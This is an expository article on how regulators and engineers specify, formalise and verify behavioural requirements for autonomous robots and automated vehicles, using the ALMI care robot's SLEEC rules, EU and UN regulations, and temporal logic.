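# How a supervising authority's requirements for autonomous robot behaviour are specified and verified

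## Background: who sets the rules for a robot and what conformity means

An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own actions without a person directing each step. Such robots help people at home, fly inspections, move goods around factories and drive on public roads. Because they can hurt people, a supervising authority, which is a body outside the manufacturer's design team, sets requirements for their behaviour and can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. A requirement states in ordinary or legal language what the robot must or must not do. Checking whether a robot meets a requirement takes some law, some safety engineering and a good deal of logic, because software can check a requirement only after someone has rewritten it in a language with exact meaning.

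One requirement for a care robot is that it must call for help when it finds a person on the floor. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through this case for ALMI, a prototype robot with an arm. ALMI helps a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a simple pasta dish at home, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire alarm. The requirement must be translated several times before anyone can judge whether the robot meets it, and each translation can go wrong independently.

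### From the authority's text to a verdict

*Defining required behaviour*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, treats specifying "sufficiently safe" behaviour as the first stage of safety assurance. For ALMI, the relevant texts include UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is not binding, and the EU's AI Act and data protection law, which are. These texts set out general principles such as dignity and transparency. Stakeholders, who can include lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users, then have to turn a principle such as beneficence into a specific rule, for example one with a deadline in minutes.

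This first link often fails because people wrote the text for other people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". A human driver knows roughly what cutting in looks like, but a program needs a distance and a speed, which the rule doesn't give. Other requirements are missing because no one thought they needed stating. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) points out that no rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings.

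The next step is a formal rule, which in the ALMI example reads "when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes", with an exception that forbids the call if the person does not assent. This is a SLEEC rule, which states a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm as a trigger, a response and any exceptions. The rule is wrong, even though its translation into logic is exact. The exception appears to respect the user's wishes, but an unconscious person cannot assent, and Calinescu and colleagues show that under this wording the robot can never get help for someone who does not respond.

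The third link is the library of permitted behaviours, which lists the actions the robot may perform and the conditions for each. A rule can require a behaviour that the library does not contain. The ALMI robot can follow a repaired assent exception only if it can tell whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and using its perception software to look for a reaction.

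The robot's own software can also cause it to break a requirement. Calinescu and colleagues imagine a design team that inadvertently lets the robot finish its current task before it switches to emergency protocols. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to obtain assent and make the call, so it misses the four-minute deadline. An automatic checker finds this sequence in the design model before anyone builds the robot.

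Once a robot is running, a checker works from a trace, a time-ordered record of the robot's events, actions and measurements. The rule is triggered by the event HumanOnFloor, which a camera and perception software record. If the camera misses the fall, the event never enters the trace, so the rule never applies and the checker reports that the robot kept it, even though the person is still on the floor.

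The last link is the verdict, and its weak point is that "conforms" covers only the rules in the set. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid care robot for diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, with nine SLEEC rules. The robot's designers decided to handle severe physical problems in its ordinary mission logic, outside those rules. This division is defensible, but conforming to all nine rules would give no assurance about what the robot does when a patient has a severe physical problem.

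### Who can say no

Fisher and colleagues distinguish regulations, which are rules, policies and laws from an acknowledged authority, from certification, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with them. Standards are documents, usually from a panel of experts, that give guidance on how to prove compliance. A verdict on compliance matters only if someone can act on it, and the bodies behind these documents have very different powers.

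The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) governs machinery and applies in full from 20 January 2027. National market surveillance authorities enforce it. When an authority finds that a machine does not comply, it must require the responsible company to correct the fault within a reasonable period. If the company does not, the authority must ensure that the machine is banned, restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled.

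Certification bodies, which the regulation calls notified bodies, act earlier. For some categories of machine, they assess the product or the maker's quality system. If a notified body finds that a requirement is not met, it must withhold the certificate. If a machine it has already approved stops complying, it must demand correction and, where necessary, suspend or withdraw the approval. Manufacturers can appeal these decisions.

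A standards committee has no comparable power. Its documents gain force when a regulator or certification body relies on them, and Fisher and colleagues note that regulators never use many standards. Strictly speaking, a committee on its own is therefore not a supervising authority, though such an authority may enforce the standards it writes.

At the other extreme, a site owner has full power over a small area. A hospital can bar a robot from a ward, cap its speed in the corridors or end the contract. A port operator can do the same on its quays. Neither can order a recall, so a robot that one hospital has removed may still be working in another.

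### Traces, models and two kinds of rule

A model is a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings, precise enough for software to work out which traces the robot could produce. A specification is the description that the robot is checked against. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the ISO vocabulary, which defines it as a detailed formulation that gives a definitive description of a system for developing or validating it. A checking tool works from the specification's formal rules.

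*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A program has the property if every sequence it can produce belongs to the set. Similarly, a robot conforms if every trace, or sequence of states, belongs to the set of traces that keep the rules. This claim differs greatly depending on whether "every trace" means every trace the robot can produce or every trace someone has observed.

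Alpern and Schneider then separate two kinds of property.

- A safety property rules out some bad event. Formally, if an execution σ violates the property P, then σ has a finite opening part after which every possible continuation also violates P. The damage happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later can undo it. "The robot never drives down the stairs" is a safety rule.
- A liveness property requires some good event. Formally, every finite partial execution α has some continuation β such that the whole sequence αβ satisfies P. However long the good event has failed to arrive, it still could. "The robot eventually returns to its charger" is a liveness rule.

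"Safety" is a technical term here and covers rules unrelated to injury, such as a rule that the robot never speaks before seven in the morning. Adding a deadline changes a rule's class. "The robot eventually calls for help" is a liveness rule, but "the robot calls for help within four minutes" is a safety rule, because once four minutes have passed without a call, no later action can repair the trace. Monitoring software can therefore detect a missed deadline but never a violation of an "eventually" rule.

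Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Suppose the robot must stay beside the fallen person until help arrives, and help must arrive. Never leaving early is the safety part, and help eventually arriving is the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every execution except those in P̄ but outside P. The intersection of P̄ and L is then P. If L were not a liveness property, one could remove executions from P̄ to get a smaller safety property that still contained P, which would contradict the definition of P̄.

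Distinguishing safety from liveness is useful in practice because they need different proofs. To prove safety, one usually finds a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad event. A liveness proof typically uses a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of tasks left before the robot is free to dock.

If an authority writes only "never" rules, a robot can comply by staying switched off. Fisher and colleagues give the example of automated air traffic control, which could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They propose that regulators specify how busy the system has to be, for instance by setting a maximum wait for clearance in safe conditions.

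### The right robot and the right rule

In engineering, verification means checking whether the robot satisfies its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification describes what people need. Some workplaces use the two words interchangeably. The ALMI design that finishes its errand first fails verification. The assent exception fails validation, since a robot could follow it perfectly and leave an unconscious person without help.

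The European Union's machinery regulation provides for both failures. An authority that takes a non-compliant machine off the market must say whether the machine failed to meet the legal requirements or the standard applied to it was deficient. Under a separate article, if a machine meets every essential requirement but is still dangerous, a member state must require the company to remove the risk, or else withdraw or recall the product. Compliance is therefore not a complete defence, which seems right because a sensible-looking rule can easily go wrong.

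### Two meanings of supervision

Under the machinery regulation a "supervisor" is a person, someone responsible for overseeing autonomous mobile machinery. That person works through a remote function that may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive. Robotics engineers also use the word for a piece of software that allows or blocks the robot's actions. From here on the person is the operator and the software is the supervisor. (The regulation's own "operator" is broader and takes in people who clean or repair the machine.)

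How much an operator has to do depends on how autonomous the machine is. On the scale that Fisher and colleagues adapt from the car industry, the operator of a partially autonomous system must watch it continuously and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away but must respond when the system asks. Under high autonomy, the operator may leave the system alone within set circumstances. Continuous monitoring is hard to do well, and the machinery regulation's ergonomic principles include avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration.

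In model-based supervision, a supervisor checks each of the robot's actions against an explicit model of the robot and its surroundings. The ALMI proposal includes a similar mechanism, a set of "guardrails" that monitor the robot's perceptions and decisions and constrain its actions when a rule applies. The weakness is that the model can be wrong. If it shows the user sitting safely in the kitchen when they are lying in the hall, the supervisor will let the robot carry on fetching pasta.

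The two can work together, and the regulation provides for this. An autonomous mobile machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself even when a person is sending it orders. The supervising authority is a third party that sets the requirements and judges the evidence, and it is rarely present when the robot acts.

### No violation possible, or none observed

Suppose the ALMI team fixes its design and repeats the model checking, an automatic search of all the states of a model. This time the search finds no trace with a late call. The result is strong because it covers every combination of events the model allows, including ones nobody would have thought to test. But it depends on the model being accurate, and Fisher and colleagues describe the method as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If the model includes the assumption that the camera sees every fall, the proof depends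 on that assumption.

Suppose that a hundred robots work for a year and their logs contain no late call. This evidence comes from real robots with real cameras, so it does not depend on a model of the hardware, but it covers only what happened. Fisher and colleagues consider certifying a system from a model that software has extracted from its logs, and conclude that this would establish only that the observed executions met the rules, not that other possible runs would. If no user fell that year, every log satisfies the rule trivially and provides no evidence of how the robots respond to falls.

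So "the robot conforms" can mean that no violation is possible in the model or that no violation appeared in the record. Neither implies the other. Seven kinds of evidence bear on the question, and for the rule about a person on the floor they look like this:

| Kind of evidence | What it would consist of | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Official documents | Laws, standards and a care home's own rules | What the authority requires and can enforce |
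| Theory | Definitions and theorems about rules and traces | Which rules software can decide, and by what sort of argument |
| Proof | A search of the robot's design model for late calls | No late call in any trace of the model |
| Controlled tests | Staged falls in simulation or a mock-up flat | Timely calls in the situations staged |
| Runtime monitoring | Software that times each call while the robot works | A verdict on the current run |
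| Field records | Logs and incident reports from robots in real homes | How often recorded calls came late |
| Studies with people | Trials with residents, carers and operators | How people understand the robot and respond to it |

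## What authorities' rules and standards require of robots

Laws and standards are good evidence of what an authority wants from a robot and can enforce, but they provide no evidence of how any robot behaves. Their clauses take three forms. A clause may prescribe a behaviour, such as keeping a set distance, acting within a time limit or performing a manoeuvre. It may require an outcome, typically that the machine pose no unreasonable risk, and leave the means to the manufacturer. Or it may require a process, such as running a safety management system or writing a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Process requirements regulate the manufacturer more than the machine. Most official texts mix these forms, and what anyone can check later depends largely on the mix.

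### One regulation with all three kinds of clause

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in a car park. The EU uses type approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that under this system an authority must test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it.

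One requirement protects passengers who are standing or not wearing seat belts. Where no specific traffic rule applies, their vehicle "shall not exceed a combined horizontal acceleration of" 2.4 m/s², and its acceleration may not change faster than 5 m/s³. The first limit combines acceleration along the road, a_x, with sideways acceleration in a bend, a_y. If the two add as vectors, the rule is √(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ 2.4. A shuttle that brakes at 1.8 m/s² while cornering at 1.8 m/s² would then reach about 2.5 m/s² and break the limit, though neither movement would do so alone. Software can check compliance with this limit from accelerometer readings.

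The exception is harder to check because, under the regulation, it "might be appropriate to exceed these limits", for instance in an emergency, and no program can determine what was appropriate without a further rule. The vehicle must record the start and end of every emergency operation, which helps, but the driving system makes that record, so a checker that uses it relies on the system's own classification of what counted as an emergency.

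Some requirements prescribe behaviour without setting a numerical limit. For example, if a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. Such situations are rare, and an assessor can learn little from a single swerve about why the software produced it, so they would have to examine the system's design as well as the record of its behaviour.

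The regulation requires the vehicle to be "free of unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users". It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The comparison applies within the operational design domain, the conditions, such as place, weather and time of day, in which the system is meant to work. Because the requirement concerns a rate, no single trace can satisfy or violate it, since a vehicle with a low overall risk can still crash and one with a high overall risk can go a year without crashing. Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness therefore doesn't apply, as it classifies properties of individual executions.

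The company must have "processes to manage the safety and continued compliance of the ADS", or automated driving system, for as long as the system is in use, covering problems such as worn sensors and new traffic situations. An auditor checks this at the company's offices.

The process and outcome clauses also depend on each other. The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven manual vehicles and the state of the art. These criteria set the standard for meeting the outcome clause, so the approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer chose them well.

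### Lane keeping by numbers

The EU regulation leaves automated lane keeping to an older text, UN Regulation No. 157, which shows how precisely an authority can specify behaviour in numbers. Countries adopted it in 2020 for systems that steer, brake and accelerate on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h. Its original table of following distances sets the gap at 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres, at 50 km/h and 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, at 60 km/h. After the system prompts the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts bringing the car to a stop.

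The most elaborate clause deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. Let v be the difference in speed between the two cars. The time to collision is the gap divided by v. The system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision, as the other car enters the lane, is greater than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

The formula follows from braking physics. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a distance of v²/12 to shed the speed difference v, and dividing that distance by v gives the time v/12. The extra 0.35 seconds allows for delay before the brakes take full effect. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40 km/h, the difference is 5.6 m/s and the threshold is about 0.81 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 metres. The automated car must therefore avoid a car that cuts in five metres ahead, but is not required to avoid one that cuts in four metres ahead.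 The duty also applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

A tester with a track and two instrumented cars can check these numerical requirements, and a second tester should reach the same verdict. Regulation No. 157 also has a general clause against unreasonable risk, presumably because nobody could write a formula for every object that might appear on a motorway.

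### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The newer UN rules focus much more on outcomes and processes. WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts on 24 June 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals.

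In early December 2026, neither text could by itself keep a car off the road. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules should enter into force in roughly a month. But a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, describes Regulation No. 185 as a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the member countries object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. The global regulation needs a further step in each country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, every member is expected to start its national process, and any member that cannot incorporate the text must notify the forum in writing and explain why.

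#### What the vehicle must do

The central performance clause in the January 2026 draft, which Sidley quotes, requires an outcome: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to reduce its severity. It must also detect and respond to anything relevant to the driving task, and notify the user immediately whether an attempt to switch it on has worked.

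The general standard is that the system perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade body for carmakers. The rules also prescribe a few specific behaviours. After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs otherwise. It must also comply with traffic rules, which means the whole highway code of every place where it drives, including rules as loose as the British one on cutting in.

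Sidley notes that the regulation sets no quantitative limits on performance and requires no particular technology. This was deliberate, and the Japanese co-chair explained the approach at a March 2026 session. He said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of vehicle rulemaking documents, reproduces the minutes.

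#### What the company must do

The safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, from development and production to use on the road, and the manufacturer must have it audited periodically by independent internal and external auditors. What auditors check depends partly on a guidance document that working groups were still revising in the autumn of 2026. GlobalAutoRegs records a proposed edit under which auditors would check only that channels for communicating about safety inside and outside the company exist, where the earlier guidance called for "effective communication channels". A similar edit replaces the expectation that the company actively develop its staff's competence with the existence of a training plan. Auditors can check for a plan much more easily than for competence, so the edits would make audits more uniform, but they would also make it easier for a company with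 a good plan and poorly trained engineers to pass.

In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the system and its operational design domain, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. It also sets out claims, arguments and evidence that it has identified the hazards, dealt with them and left no unreasonable risk. An independent reviewer examines the case, though the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company or what qualifications they need.

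Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, emphasises that no single test method is enough and that a manufacturer must combine simulation, controlled testing and data from real roads. The manufacturer must also show that its simulation tools are credible, so that an authority knows where the simulated results stop being reliable. The draft lets each country decide whether its authority runs confirmatory tests, and it does not precisely define the scenarios, which leaves the tester a good deal of discretion.

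### Approval that continues after the sale

Once vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report those events to the authorities and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Each vehicle carries a data storage system that is protected against tampering and has an electronic interface for investigators to retrieve the records.

The reporting duty depends on how a critical occurrence is defined, and that definition is disputed. One threshold is that somebody needed medical attention. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that this could include a person who stops at a pharmacy for a bandage. Another is that the vehicle needed a tow, but a modern automated car may need one after slight damage to a sensor. These objections are fair, though a threshold that is too high would leave unreported the minor events from which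 engineers can learn with the least harm.

Proposals on how to read the collision clause would replace a test of outcome with a process, in which a crash starts an investigation and does not by itself count as a breach. The engineering body SAE suggested, in a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that a collision during a manufacturer's road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests should trigger a root-cause analysis. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show before approval that it had addressed the causes. Collisions after deployment would go to the monitoring process. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would remove "collision" from the examples of failing the performance requirements, because the automated vehicle does not cause every collision and cannot avoid some of them. This is sensible as engineering,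 but an inspector could no longer establish a breach just by finding a crash in a trace.

Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), a legal analysis of EU Regulation 2022/1426, examines this shift. He starts from the premise that laboratory inspection cannot fully verify how an automated vehicle behaves among other road users. He builds on an account of three ways in which algorithms are opaque and adds a fourth, which arises because some behaviour emerges only from interaction in an open environment.

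Eriksson finds that the EU regulators changed three things in response. They used the operational design domain to narrow what they were approving. They tested the whole system's behaviour in scenarios and stopped inspecting each component's mechanism. They also moved part of the testing onto public roads and into surveillance after sale, so testing and deployment overlapped. He concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the public have become subjects in an expanding laboratory.

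This is evidence of how the rules distribute responsibility, not of how much harm results. A continuing experiment can be cautious, and the EU limited the size of this one. Under the small-series scheme, as reproduced by Europalov, at most 1,500 vehicles of a type could be registered in the Union each year. An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 lifted this limit for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Car parks are a reasonable first choice for lifting it because vehicles there move slowly in a confined space. Eriksson's description still fits, because regulators are learning from vehicles in use around pedestrians who did not volunteer.

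### Factory machines, drones and humanoids

The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, bars autonomous mobile machinery from operating without a supervisory function. It defines this function as remote, non-continuous supervision through a device that receives information or alerts and can give limited orders. The information must give the human supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The regulation also prescribes the few orders that the supervisor can give remotely.

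An engineer can easily turn the ban on operating without the function into a formal rule. The requirement for a "complete and accurate view" is far harder to formalise, because it depends on what the person understands as well as what the screen displays.

The regulation also specifies who checks compliance. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports an early case. TÜV SÜD, a German certification group, assessed a driverless tractor that tows goods around ports and logistics yards and runs on software from the British company Oxa. Its assessors examined the tractor's perception, collision avoidance and protection against cyberattack. TÜV SÜD describes the tractor as the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions.

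Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, told Browning that from January such machinery "can no longer be self-declared" by its maker and that a notified body will have to assess it before it is sold in Europe. The regulation's list is worded more narrowly, covering safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly self-evolving through machine learning. This leaves room to argue about whether it covers a neural network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

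The certificate shows that an independent assessor accepted the evidence for this machine, but it does not estimate how often the tractor will fail to detect a person on a crowded quay. The first certified tractors are going to a port in Dubai, where European market surveillance authorities cannot recall them, so the port's operator and the local authorities will have to act if something goes wrong.

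The EU's drone rules set fixed limits for low-risk flights and require a risk assessment for most others. Implementing Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since the end of 2020, puts low-risk flights in an "open" category. In this category, for example, the drone must normally stay within 120 metres of the nearest point of the ground, which anyone with an altimeter can check. A flight outside the category's limits generally moves to a "specific" category, where the operator has to assess the risk and usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority.

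A rule that prescribes a specific safety measure may not suit every robot. Cutting the power is a natural emergency stop for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged humanoid robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In 2025 an ISO committee was drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such a standard is finished, manufacturers have to justify their robots' safety using general safety principles and standards written for stable machines.

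### Should a rule prescribe behaviour or require an outcome?

Prescriptive clauses are useful because any competent tester can check them and every manufacturer faces the same test. US law partly requires this, since federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own cars against them.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, supported adoption of the UN text but criticised several of its requirements. It said that the comparison with a competent and careful driver has no defined baseline, and that the ban on causing collisions does not allow for obscured sensors, other people's unpredictable behaviour or the physics of stopping. It also said that a duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, without any indication of how many are enough, creates "an infinite test space". The Alliance objects equally to detailed process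 clauses, such as a demand to document the qualifications of individual simulation staff, and wants measurable performance targets for defined scenarios.

Hardly anyone can supply those targets yet. NHTSA has acknowledged, in a passage the carmakers quote, that the necessary data, methods and metrics "do not yet exist". In the meantime, the Alliance recommends requiring the absence of unreasonable risk, which it calls more workable. But that standard has no numerical target either, so the complaint about the careful-driver standard seems to apply to it too.

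Some simple measurements help distinguish dangerous driving from normal driving. A European Commission presentation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, reported tests of candidate indicators on a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The result for distance is strong enough to justify rules about it, but distance can't stand in for safety because it would classify some safe driving as dangerous and some driving that leads to a crash as safe.

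One argument for outcome clauses is that they can cover designs the rule-writer did not foresee. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, favours rules about what the driving system must accomplish over rules about its sensors or algorithms. Outcome clauses also leave fewer gaps, because "no unreasonable risk" covers a new hazard without an amendment.

The usual objection is that manufacturers will then judge themselves by different measures, and the UN guidance partly supports it. A proposed passage on the competent and careful driver, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would let a manufacturer model a reference driver, assess behaviours directly, or combine approaches, with no presumption that any of these is better. Two companies could then meet the same clause using tests that can't be compared. British law reformers faced this problem earlier. According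 to the Scottish Law Commission, their consultation considered a competent and careful driver alongside two other benchmarks: a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, and a standard safer than the average human driver. Some respondents said all three were too low, and there were also calls for any standard to be measurable.

To address uneven self-assessment, AAMVA proposes independent third-party review of each safety case, with a public summary. The carmakers object that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN text. If they are right, the effectiveness of an outcome clause is limited by the small number of people qualified to question the argument that a vehicle meets it.

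New designs also make it harder to carry out the processes that support outcome clauses. Japan has raised the case of end-to-end driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. An outcome clause can apply to such a system, whereas a prescriptive rule about a separate object detector could not. But according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan's paper raises concerns including poor reproducibility and the difficulty of analysing root causes after an accident. The proposed reading of the collision clause relies on root-cause analysis.

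A single rule can combine most of what both sides want. The cut-in clause of Regulation No. 157 requires an outcome, avoiding the crash, but it states in numbers when the duty applies and leaves the manufacturer free to choose the sensors and the braking strategy. Whoever writes such a rule must define the situation in advance, which is feasible for a car changing lanes on a motorway but much less so for a crowded junction or a hospital ward.

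Authorities need a way to judge whether a robot meets even a broad outcome clause, and the UN texts are unfinished on this point. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom compared the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with the section on how authorities assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the UK found requirements with no specific assessment provision, assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement, and differences in wording between the two. It asked whether countries should keep the assessment section as it is, align it with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Until they decide, authorities have to devise their own checks for requirements that have no matching assessment provision.

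## Turning written requirements into rules a machine can check

Calinescu and colleagues describe how a team can turn written requirements into formal rules for the ALMI care robot. The team lists what the robot can sense and do, writes rules in those terms, and checks the rules for faults before building anything that depends on them. If the team finds a problem at any step, it may have to return to an earlier one, for instance when a rule needs a sensor that the robot lacks. If no workable combination of capabilities and rules exists, the team cancels the robot, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

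### From a principle to a rule

The list of capabilities contains events and measures. An event happens at an instant, such as HumanOnFloor or CallEmergencySupport. A measure is a value the robot can read whenever it needs to, such as userOccupied, which is true while the user is doing something that the robot should not interrupt. (Event names start with a capital letter and measure names with a small one.)

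No sensor detects autonomy or dignity, so stakeholders choose a measurable proxy for each principle. For autonomy they chose assent, which the robot checks through voice recognition and records in the measure humanAssents. The team included this measure because of the ethical frameworks, although the robot could place an emergency call without it. A proxy usually loses some information. For example, humanAssents is false both when a person refuses help and when a person cannot speak.

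The team then writes each rule in the SLEEC language. R1, for example, reads "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". "When" introduces the trigger, "then" the response, "within" the deadline and "unless" an exception, which can have its own response. "Otherwise" adds a fallback for a missed deadline. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a rule for a firefighting drone, which must sound an alarm within two seconds of starting its camera near a person, otherwise return to base. A rule can also forbid an action, but only for a stated time, because an open-ended ban would disable the action permanently.

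The word "unless" is hard to translate into logic. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) discusses the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Most listeners infer that if she is in Rome, she doesn't attend. But a speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely, so the inference is not part of the sentence's meaning. Strictly, "φ unless ψ" means only ¬ψ → φ (if ψ is false, φ holds). The rule needs an explicit "in which case" clause to specify what happens when ψ is true.

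Their main example is a nursing-home robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them after all. Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be an obligation to open the curtains, n an obligation not to, and s an obligation to explain. The rule becomes

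(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o).

Before writing this, someone had to notice that the original English used "tells" both for the user instructing the robot and for the robot informing the user of a fact.

The strict reading matters for ALMI. A rule that only required a call "unless the person does not assent" would leave the robot free to call or not when assent was missing. The ALMI rule also bans the call in that case, and both of its faults come from that ban.

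### The same rules in temporal logic

Checking tools generally work on a formal logic underneath the SLEEC wording. *Signal temporal logic* is a widely used one, and *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) sets out its main operators:

- □[u,v] φ means that φ holds at every moment between u and v time units from now ("always").
- ◇[u,v] φ means that φ holds at some moment in that period ("eventually").
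- φ U[u,v] ψ means that ψ becomes true in that period and φ holds until it does ("until").

If □ has no time bounds, it covers the rest of the trace. With times in minutes, R2, which requires an emergency call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, becomes

□(SmokeDetectorAlarm → ◇[0,2] CallEmergencySupport).

R3, the rule about a person on the floor, needs two formulas, one for each value of the assent measure:

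□((HumanOnFloor ∧ humanAssents) → ◇[0,4] CallEmergencySupport)

□((HumanOnFloor ∧ ¬humanAssents) → □[0,4] ¬CallEmergencySupport).

The exception changes an "eventually" into an "always not". Software can do this translation automatically. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) proves that its version, which uses a different logic, preserves the rules' meaning. The remaining mistakes are mostly in the written requirements themselves.

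Signal temporal logic also handles numbers. The EU limit on a shuttle's combined acceleration, leaving aside the emergency exception, is written as □(√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ 2.4). For such a formula, a tool can report whether a trip met the limit and by what margin. A trip that peaked at 2.5 m/s² has a margin of −0.1, and one that peaked at 1.9 has a margin of 0.5.

### What goes wrong with the ALMI rules

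| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | SmokeDetectorAlarm | Call within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | HumanOnFloor | Call within 4 minutes | No assent: no call for 4 minutes |
| R3, revised | HumanOnFloor | Call within 4 minutes | No assent and the person is responsive: no call for 1 minute |

Each original rule looks reasonable on its own. But suppose the user falls and does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later.

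| Time after the fall | Event | Under R2 | Under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The user falls, no assent | Nothing required | Call forbidden until 4:00 |
| 1:00 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call required by 3:00 | Call still forbidden |
| 3:00 | R2's deadline passes | Broken if there was no call | Broken if there was a call |
| 4:00 | The ban ends | Too late to comply | Call allowed |

The robot must break one rule or the other, and no improvement to its hardware or planning would help. In general, R3 bans the call during the period [0, 4], and if the alarm sounds at time t, R2 requires a call during [t, t + 2]. The rules conflict when the ban covers the whole of the second period, which happens when t + 2 ≤ 4. So any alarm from the moment of the fall until two minutes afterwards creates a conflict. An alarm at two and a half minutes does not, because the ban ends at 4:00 and the deadline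 is 4:30. (In their prose, Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes and describe a conflict for any alarm within three minutes of the fall. The four-minute ban in their table of rules gives the two-minute danger period.)

An alarm before the fall can cause the same problem. If the alarm sounded a minute before the fall and the robot has not yet called, it must call within the next minute, but R3 now forbids the call for four minutes. A robot that always called immediately would avoid this, but R2 allows it to wait.

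The other fault can leave an unconscious person without help. The ban lapses after four minutes, but R3 doesn't then require a call, so a robot that stood beside the person indefinitely would comply.

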